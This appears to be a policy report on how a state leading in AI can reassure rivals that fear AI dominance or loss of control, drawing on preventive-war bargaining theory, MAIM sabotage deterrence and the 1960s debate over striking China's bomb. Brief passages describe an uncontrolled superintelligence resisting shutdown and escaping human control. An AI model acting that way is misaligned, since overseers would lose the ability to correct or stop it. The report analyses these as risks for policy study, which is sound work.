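# Reassuring a rival that fears AI dominance and a rival that fears loss of control

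## Two fears about a rival's AI and what an assurance is

In international relations, an assurance is a promise or arrangement meant to convince another state that it will come to no harm if it holds back. Governments have long exchanged assurances about nuclear weapons, borders and alliances. Advanced artificial intelligence creates a new need for them, because one country may get far enough ahead to frighten others into sabotage or war. This report calls the country that is ahead the leading state and the country that feels threatened the rival. The rival must choose between accepting an assurance and acting against the leading state. Most writers on the subject treat the United States as the leading state and China as the rival, but the reasoning does not depend on which countries fill these roles.

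A large American AI project is hard to hide from China. In November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranked first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, tracks such sites using satellite images and permits, and a state intelligence service can do the same. These sources show how big a site is and how fast it is growing, but not what its chips are being used for.

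Suppose Chinese analysts learn by other means that a company has begun a training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model) at such a site and intends the model to take over its AI research. They may not be much reassured that the company is private. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of Chinese military researchers who saw Google DeepMind, the maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

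The analysts now have two reasons to worry. The run might work and give Washington a system it can use against China, or it might produce a system that nobody controls, which would harm China along with everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that "survival is threatened" if the state building the AI loses control of it, and also if that state keeps control and the AI is powerful.

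### Dominance and loss of control

Both fears concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that fears dominance worries that the leading state will control such a system and use it to coerce or subjugate the rival. At the extreme, the rival expects the leading state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. They call the use of such an advantage against another country's survival "trampling".

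Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a lesser degree of superiority, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state might be able to wreck a country's infrastructure with one cyberweapon but would still face nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will give any state a greater advantage than this. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that decoys, mobile launchers and smuggled bombs would keep a well-prepared nuclear power safe from conquest, even by a country with far better AI. If he is right, a rival that fears dominance overestimates the danger, but its generals cannot test his claim in advance, and it will act on what it believes.

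A rival that fears loss of control fears that the leading state's AI will escape human control and harm everyone, including the rival. The AI could do this without being hostile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry most about a system whose goals harm people as a by-product, for instance because it consumes resources they need. Such a system would also have a strong incentive to stop anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would defeat almost any goal it had. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slower route to loss of control, in which armies and firms hand one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back.

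An outside observer will struggle to tell which danger a project poses, because the same activity can lead to either. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done entirely by AI systems. They imagine a system that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. That could give the leading state supremacy. They also consider loss of control the default outcome of this process, at least if people run it at full speed.

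### Preventive attack and the threat of sabotage

A rival with either fear may consider a preventive attack. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses the term for armed force, or related means such as cyberattack, that a state uses to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. (In a preemptive attack, by contrast, the attacker expects to be attacked and tries to strike first.) The targets could include data centers, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them.

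Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and either country would be attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the temptation to sabotage a rival's AI project into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States make it known that they will sabotage any rival project that threatens their survival, which discourages everyone from starting one. The measures range from spying and quiet tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence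 Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr finds the threat hard to believe. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike.

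### Two questions that separate the fears

A leading state that wants to reassure a rival has to know what the rival fears, and two hypothetical questions help it find out.

A rival that would still object to a perfectly controllable AI system fears dominance, because the only danger left would come from the people who control it.

If the rival would still object to an unsafe system that it owned jointly with the leading state, it fears loss of control, since a genuine co-owner has no reason to fear being dominated.

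The questions also have a numerical form. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the race with separate quantities for the winner's advantage, W, and the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C. They measure C against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. W runs from 0, where the winner gains no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes all. C can go above 1, because extinction could cost a state more than any victory would bring, and it falls on developer and rival alike. Now let p be the chance that the leading state's project escapes control. If we simplify the model and ignore the rival's own chances in the race, the harm that the rival expects from the project is roughly

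(1 − p) × W + p × C

Perfect control sets p to zero and leaves only W, while joint ownership sets W to zero and leaves only p × C. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. At that risk, a rival that expects the winner to take all should worry more about loss of control than about dominance once C passes about 5.7. The 15 percent is a loose estimate from expert surveys, so the exact threshold means little. But the formula shows how two governments can agree on the odds of an accident and still disagree about whether dominance or loss of control is the greater danger.

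Three governments might watch the same American training run with different fears. In the first, generals make AI policy and think of AI as an obedient weapon. This government would object to a perfectly controllable American system, but it would gladly take a half share in an unsafe one because it does not believe in the danger. The second is an old American ally that listens to computer scientists who expect superintelligence to escape its makers' control. It could live with a perfectly controllable American system, but co-owning an unsafe one would not satisfy it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state began an intelligence recursion. The third government has both fears and would object to either arrangement. If the leading state eases only one of those fears, this government still has a reason to attack.

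Some governments may not object in either case. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Sabotaging the American effort would then undermine Beijing's own plan.

Answers to such questions need careful handling because a rival has reason to distort them. A government that fears dominance can complain about safety instead, which sounds less selfish and would slow the leading state just as well. A government may also hold both fears, since it includes both generals and computer scientists. China's public signals in September 2026 suggested both. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, contrasted President Trump's wish to keep "leading China in AI" with Chinese experts' warnings that no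 winner could escape the risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers who had already been preparing for some of those risks.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

The leading state can also threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks its data centers. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why such a threat is not enough. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who also believes he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise he has no reason to stop. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, from the same book, Schelling makes the point that the threatened pain has to appear to depend on what the victim does.

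A rival will not expect holding back to save it if it believes the training run will end in its subjugation or in a disaster that kills its people, so the threat of retaliation loses much of its force. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war. Schelling noted that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

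MAIM also requires assurances, this time from the state that threatens sabotage. That state has to persuade the leading state that it won't attack a halted project or a data center that only runs consumer services. Otherwise the leading state gains nothing by stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and propose inspections to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones.

Threats and assurances can weaken each other. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a threat more severe and believable also undermine the promise to withhold it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that the credibility of a state's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. The assurance dilemma is a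 problem for a state that leads in AI, because the power behind its threats may be what frightens its rival.

However, an imperfect assurance can be enough, because it only has to keep the rival from concluding that attacking is better than waiting. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it for trampling. Each of these doubts makes the rival easier to reassure.

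### What an assurance can be about

Some assurances concern intentions. The leading state remains free to acquire the power but promises not to use it in certain ways. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave.

Other assurances concern capabilities, or what the leading state's systems will be able to do. That state might forgo superintelligence, accept a cap on its compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), or let inspectors check that a system cannot act outside human control.

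An assurance can also cover how to divide the gains. The leading state offers the rival a share of the medicines, technology or income that AI produces, so that the leader's success leaves the rival better off. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". Those guardrails could turn out to involve any of these.

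All of them are relevant to the fear of dominance. Promises about intentions are the easiest to make and probably the hardest to believe, since they concern what a state will do once nobody can enforce them (a commitment problem, in bargaining theory). On their own, they do very little to address the fear of loss of control, because a government cannot promise kindness on behalf of a system that does not obey it. A share of the gains has the same weakness, because there may be no gains to share. A rival with this fear will want to know what the leading state is building and how safely, and will want verification, meaning some way to check.

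### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Two of Mueller's three approaches to averting a preventive attack are "protect and preempt" and "threaten and respond". Under the first, the leading state hardens, hides, disperses or duplicates its AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, or it destroys the rival's means of attack beforehand. The state pays most of the cost up front, and an attacker can still target whatever is left unguarded. Under the second, the leading state threatens a response severe enough to make an attack look not worthwhile. This works much better against a missile strike, where the attacker is obvious, than against sabotage that the victim may never trace.

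Assurances belong to the approach that Mueller calls "reassure and reward", which makes holding back look more attractive. His examples include joint development by American and Chinese firms, openness about AI projects, and even deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure exposed to attack. He thinks the approach may, for now, work better with other countries than with China. But if Schelling is right, a state that relies mainly on threats still needs it.

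The approaches conflict most plainly over protection. A state cannot make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. Hendrycks and colleagues favor exposure. They compare fortified data centers to the missile defenses that the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972, and recommend an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr wants to combine hardening and dispersal with promises of restraint. The disagreement is partly about whether the rival sees sabotage as its last safeguard. If it does, fortification removes that safeguard, whether the rival fears domination or an accident. Other protective steps carry less of this risk. Mueller singles out better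 tools for tracing cyberattacks, which make retaliation more credible without threatening a rival that has no plans to attack.

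## Why promises fail when power is about to shift

A promise not to dominate can fail even when the leading state means it and the rival would like to accept it, because the promise covers a time when the leading state will be strong enough to ignore it. Bargaining theory, which treats war as a failure to agree on terms, explains when this problem is enough to cause a war.

### The puzzle of costly war

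War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what prevents such agreements. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

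Fearon proves that deals both sides prefer to war exist under fairly mild assumptions. The two sides must recognize that there is some true probability of victory, their leaders must not be risk-seeking, and they must be able to divide the prize. Saying that a state went to war because it expected to gain therefore explains little, since it could have gained more from a deal.

Some leaders are irrational, and some start wars whose harms fall on other people. Fearon thinks such cases matter but sets them aside. He considers three explanations for why rational leaders who act for their whole country might still go to war.

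One problem is private information. A state knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve, and it has reasons to bluff or to hide what it knows. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and revealing the war plan might have ruined it.

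States may also fight because they cannot divide what they want, such as a throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually pay each other or trade concessions on other issues.

The remaining explanation is the commitment problem. There is a deal both sides prefer to war, but at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it, and no authority above states can make them keep it.

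Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for a throne, with the odds matched to their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't do this because the loser might refuse to honor the draw.

### War without a misunderstanding

In Fearon's account of preventive war, the two states agree about who would win now and later. They understand each other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the costs of fighting. The weakening state attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once the other is stronger, even if it does not expect to be invaded. Fearon points out that Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have had great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil.

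Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 had a similar basis. A stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, without attacking either country. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing, since Russia's new strength would have drawn it into a bolder policy whatever it had first intended. He does not claim that this alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but their fear of its growing strength made them more willing to risk war.

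Better information about a rival doesn't always help keep the peace. Powell notes that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As Britain became surer of what he wanted, it became more willing to fight.

Powell finds the same mechanism in conflicts that look quite different. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates instead gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A concession can have the same effect if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of its main reasons was that it feared he would use them to press for more.

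### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power it takes for promises to fail. Suppose the leading state and its rival are dividing a prize, such as territory, trade or political influence, worth 1 each year. Both apply a discount factor of 0.9, which means they value next year's prize at 0.9 today, the following year's at 0.81, and so on. The whole stream is then worth 10 today, with 1 coming from this year and 9 from later years. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream.

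The rival would win a war today with probability 0.40 and would suffer losses of 1, so fighting now is worth 0.40 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it.

If the rival holds back, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year it will be weaker and can get only as much as it could expect from a war. If its chance of winning falls to 0.35, a war next year would be worth 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 to the rival. That equals a quarter of every year's prize, so the leading state will offer a quarter and no more. Those quarters are worth 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 today. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 in total, which is enough for the rival to hold back.

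If the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.05 instead, a later war would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 to it. It would not fight then even if the leading state gave it nothing, so it can expect to get nothing. Peace is worth only the 1 it gets this year, so the rival fights now.

| Rival's later chance of winning | Its share of each later prize | Most that peace is worth | Rival's choice (fighting now is worth 3) |
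|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 25% | 3.25 | Holds back |
| 0.32 | 22% | about 3 | Roughly indifferent |
| 0.20 | 10% | 1.9 | Fights |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | Fights |

The threshold is about 0.32. Fearon's general condition gives the same figure. Let δ be the discount factor, c the rival's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ the leading state's chances of winning now and later. The rival attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

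With the numbers above, 0.9 × p₂ − 0.60 must be more than 0.01. This condition holds once p₂, the leading state's later chance, exceeds about 0.68, which leaves the rival with less than 0.32.

A fall as small as 0.40 to 0.32 can start a war, and raising the cost of war may do little to prevent it. If war costs the rival 2 instead of 1, the threshold moves only from 0.32 to 0.31, because a higher cost makes fighting less attractive today but also weakens the rival's bargaining position later. But once the cost passes 3, war is worth less than this year's prize alone, and the rival will hold back no matter how weak it expects to become. Costs in this model are relative to the stakes, so a state that believes its survival is in question will count the same destruction as a smaller cost.

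### What an assurance would have to do

The war in the bad case is a waste for both sides. Suppose the leading state also loses 1 by fighting. It then expects 0.60 × 10 − 1 = 5 from the war, while the rival expects 3, so 2 of the original 10 are lost.

They could avoid this loss if the leading state gave the rival all of this year's prize and guaranteed it about 22 percent of every later one. The rival would get 1 now and 2 from later years, which matches what it expects from war. The leading state would get 7 instead of 5, so it could offer the rival slightly more and both would prefer peace.

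But a year later the leading state could keep everything, because the rival would have a 5 percent chance of winning a war over the broken promise and would not fight. Both governments can foresee this, so the guarantee restores peace only if someone can still enforce it after the shift.

The leading state might not bargain as hard as this. Fearon assumes that the stronger state takes everything the weaker one won't fight for. Powell assumes that the most it can credibly concede is whatever leaves it no worse off than fighting would. After the shift, war would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 to the leading state, so the rival could hope for at most 15 percent of each later prize, less than the 22 percent it needs. Under Powell's assumption, the rival would fight only if its later chance of winning fell below about 0.12, but at 0.05 it fights under either assumption. Powell's general rule is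 that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

Signals of good intentions can help when a rival is unsure of the leading state's motives, but they don't solve this problem by themselves, because here the rival already knows those motives. Patell and Guest, drawing on Powell, call the AI version of this the "power shift problem". An assurance has to work in a future where the leading state is far less constrained and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial.

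Other remedies change the bargain. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so can save it from attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its neighbors make compensating gains. In the example, the leading state would have to give up enough strength to keep the rival's later chance above 0.32.

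The leading state could also pay the rival in advance. The rival needs 3 today and this year's prize is worth only 1, but the leading state might borrow the other 2 against its future income. The rival would then no longer have to trust the leading state, but lenders would have to trust it to repay them. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard model and finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

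### The premises of the argument

The case for a preventive attack depends on five premises:

1. The shift in power is large. Afterwards, the rival can expect terms so poor that fighting now looks better.
2. The shift is fast. It arrives before the leading state can compensate the rival out of what there is to share in the meantime.
3. The rival foresees the shift while it can still act.
4. The rival can prevent the shift. An attack would stop it, or delay it for long enough to be worth the cost.
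5. Nobody can enforce a deal afterwards, and the leading state will have a reason to break it.

If all five are true, a rational rival attacks even though both sides would prefer an enforceable deal. If any one is false, the rival no longer has this reason to attack, though it may have others.

The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance fell from 0.40 to 0.05 in seven equal yearly steps, the leading state could offer enough each year to keep the peace.

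The rival may fight even if it isn't certain the shift is coming. Suppose its chance of winning will either fall to 0.05 next year or stay at 0.40 permanently. It will fight now if it thinks the fall is more than about 26 percent likely. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* also finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous.

The fourth premise, that the winner of a war gets its way forever, is easy to overlook because Fearon builds it into his model. A raid that sets a project back by a year is worth much less than a permanent victory. The leading state may rebuild, and it will probably be angrier and more careful.

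Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, qualify the claim that war can start without any misunderstanding. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments rather than from economic growth, which is hard to halt. If a rival can see such an investment clearly, its threat to attack deters the other state from making it, and peace holds. If the investment is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. Its rival, knowing this, may strike on suspicion. An AI project is a deliberate investment that outsiders can see only in part, so MAIM depends heavily on what each side can observe.

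A state may also want to attack when no shift in power is coming. Powell shows that this can happen when deterring an opponent year after year costs more than a war to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. An assurance that deals only with a future shift in power would not help a rival strained by the cost of an endless arms race.

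### The attack on China's bomb that never came

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The theory is difficult to test statistically because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains, tests must measure what leaders expected and not just the power they had. Government archives sometimes show those expectations directly, as with the American debate about China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States was then in the position of the rival in the example, because it was stronger than China but expected to lose some of its advantage.

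An adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the decade (Burr and Richelson 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). The head of the American arms control agency remembered him musing about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. Officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. They also approached the Soviet Union about acting together, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused.

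Robert Johnson, a China expert at the State Department, doubted that the shift would be large. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not pose a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. In his April 1964 study, quoted in Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014), he found that the bomb did not justify "great political costs or high military risks". Johnson also doubted that an attack would prevent the shift, because it might miss important sites and Beijing would keep working on the bomb.

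Events supported him on that last point. American analysts expected China to use plutonium and had found a reactor at Baotou that could make it. But the first device China tested, on October 16, 1964, used highly enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts thought had not been running long enough to produce it. Bombing only the Baotou reactor would not have stopped the test.

Other officials were more alarmed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. An office in the Defense Department assumed that China's arsenal would grow rapidly and warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Johnson and the Defense Department disagreed about how far and how fast China's program would shift the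 balance.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers provisionally ruled out a strike, according to a memorandum published by Burr in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*. The administration was in the middle of an election campaign and had no Soviet partner. Even after the test, George Rathjens of the arms control agency argued that Robert Johnson had underrated the benefits of an attack, which he thought might discourage other countries from building their own bombs.

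## Whether the argument applies to superintelligence

A rival deciding whether to attack has to guess whether each of the five premises is true, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. The American officials who argued over China's bomb, by contrast, knew what a bomb could do.

### How large the shift would be

Fearon, who devised the model of preventive war, doubts that AI will shift power between nuclear states very much. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he uses the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States', and an economy that is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. Now it can deter an invasion alone, and having thousands more warheads has not helped the United States make it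 give up its bombs. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

To escape this situation, a state with advanced AI would have to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defense against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that AI could even reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on the opponent's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

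The defender also has cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, send orders using random codes printed on paper, and choose its plans by tossing a coin in private. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, China could move its missile submarines into Qinghai Lake and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

A defensive shield has similar weaknesses. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that expects a shield to stop its missiles can find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders. Russia's worries about American missile defenses appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

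Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he objects to assuming that AI can do anything physics allows. Anyone who believed that would have to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing for such powers would also make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them.

If Fearon is right, AI might still help the leading state win disputes over minor territory. But in the earlier example, a rival won't attack if war would cost it more than 3 relative to the stakes, however weak it expects to become. Attacking a nuclear power over a minor dispute would probably cost far more than that. On vital matters, the rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation. That threat also casts doubt on the premise that nobody could enforce a deal after the shift.

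This reasoning doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't apply to a rival that fears loss of control, because that rival cannot deter an uncontrolled AI by threatening the country that built it. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They worry less about any particular weapon than about a country with superhuman scientists and engineers being able to keep fielding new weapons faster than others could respond. They also expect Russia to take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

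They reply that Fearon meets each imagined threat with a countermeasure, and countermeasures take time. But they do not explain how a superintelligence would find a bomb already hidden in a city, and a rival could take many of Fearon's precautions in advance. They are more convincing when they say that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about what they are building. Fearon's case is good evidence that nuclear deterrence would survive, but a government that relied on it and was wrong would have no chance to correct the mistake.

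### How fast it would come

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. He thinks many of the advantages would take years to become usable, because new discoveries would need testing and new products would need factories. On this view, there would be no single moment when either country could impose its will on the other.

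He wrote this earlier in 2026, and evidence of faster progress has appeared since. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

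Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much greater speedup for the researchers themselves. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

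The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions largely because of METR's findings. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is.

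OpenAI then published data on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Part of this jump may be a one-time recovery. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may then have applied two years of research at once. The measure also leaves out later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from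 those later stages. The data therefore support the view that progress has sped up, but not that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

There is also evidence that AI handles real work less well than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time was too high by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress afterward.

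Fast research doesn't necessarily shift power fast enough to cause a war. In the example, the rival's chance of winning can fall from 0.40 to 0.05 without war if it falls in five equal yearly steps, but not in four. With five steps, it drops to 0.33 in the first year, just above the threshold of about 0.32. With four, it drops to about 0.31, and the rival attacks. Mueller, writing in 2025 for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, assumed that once human-level AI arrived, major countries would need more than a few years to integrate it widely into their economies and armed forces. On that schedule, concessions might keep pace with the shift. But if superintelligence could design weapons and run the factories that make them, power might shift much faster than that.

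The delay in building weapons is less reassuring to a rival that fears loss of control. Lifland and colleagues say that AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make sure it does what its makers intend). A misaligned one could become dangerous long before any army learned to use it.

### Whether a rival could see it coming

A rival that wants to stop a shift in power has to know when the shift is about to happen. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the rival probably won't know. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more and gives them much less to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American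 ones.

Even if intelligence services knew what to look for, they would have to follow many laboratories at once, and they might not understand a breakthrough until after it had happened. Closer monitoring could also make matters worse. A spy who learns how near a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the laboratory's government may treat monitoring as theft.

Arnold worries that American analysts could err in either direction. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design altogether. A government that fears missing a real attempt at superintelligence may decide that attacking too early is the safer mistake, and an opponent that expects this reasoning has a reason to strike first. Poor visibility therefore makes an attack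 harder to time well, but not necessarily less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a rival would have months or years to act between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They agree that poor visibility could lead to miscalculation, but they think any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without their deterrence plan.

AI companies have started to reveal more about their progress. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its loss curve, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But a company can choose what to reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign government would have to judge Anthropic's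 progress with less information than METR had, unless it obtained more through spying.

### Whether an attack would prevent it

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could work. The largest data centers are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Mazarr's objection that neither country could hit hundreds of sites without nuclear weapons applies mainly to bombing, and much less to cyberattacks or blocking the supply of chips.

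But these methods offer only a delay. The rival would gain most if it could use the time to catch up, or to protect its nuclear forces in the ways Fearon describes. Theft might also be easier than sabotage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. That would make it easier for China to copy American work, as Mueller suggested it might prefer to do.

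The leading state may be more tempted to attack than its rival. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how the factors that affect the risk of preventive war apply to AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and consider three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop another state from getting one.

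The five premises suggest a reason for this. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, but one that already has the monopoly knows what the technology can do and can attack while it is ahead. The rival may therefore want assurance that the leading state won't sabotage the rival's AI projects, as well as that it won't use its own AI to dominate.

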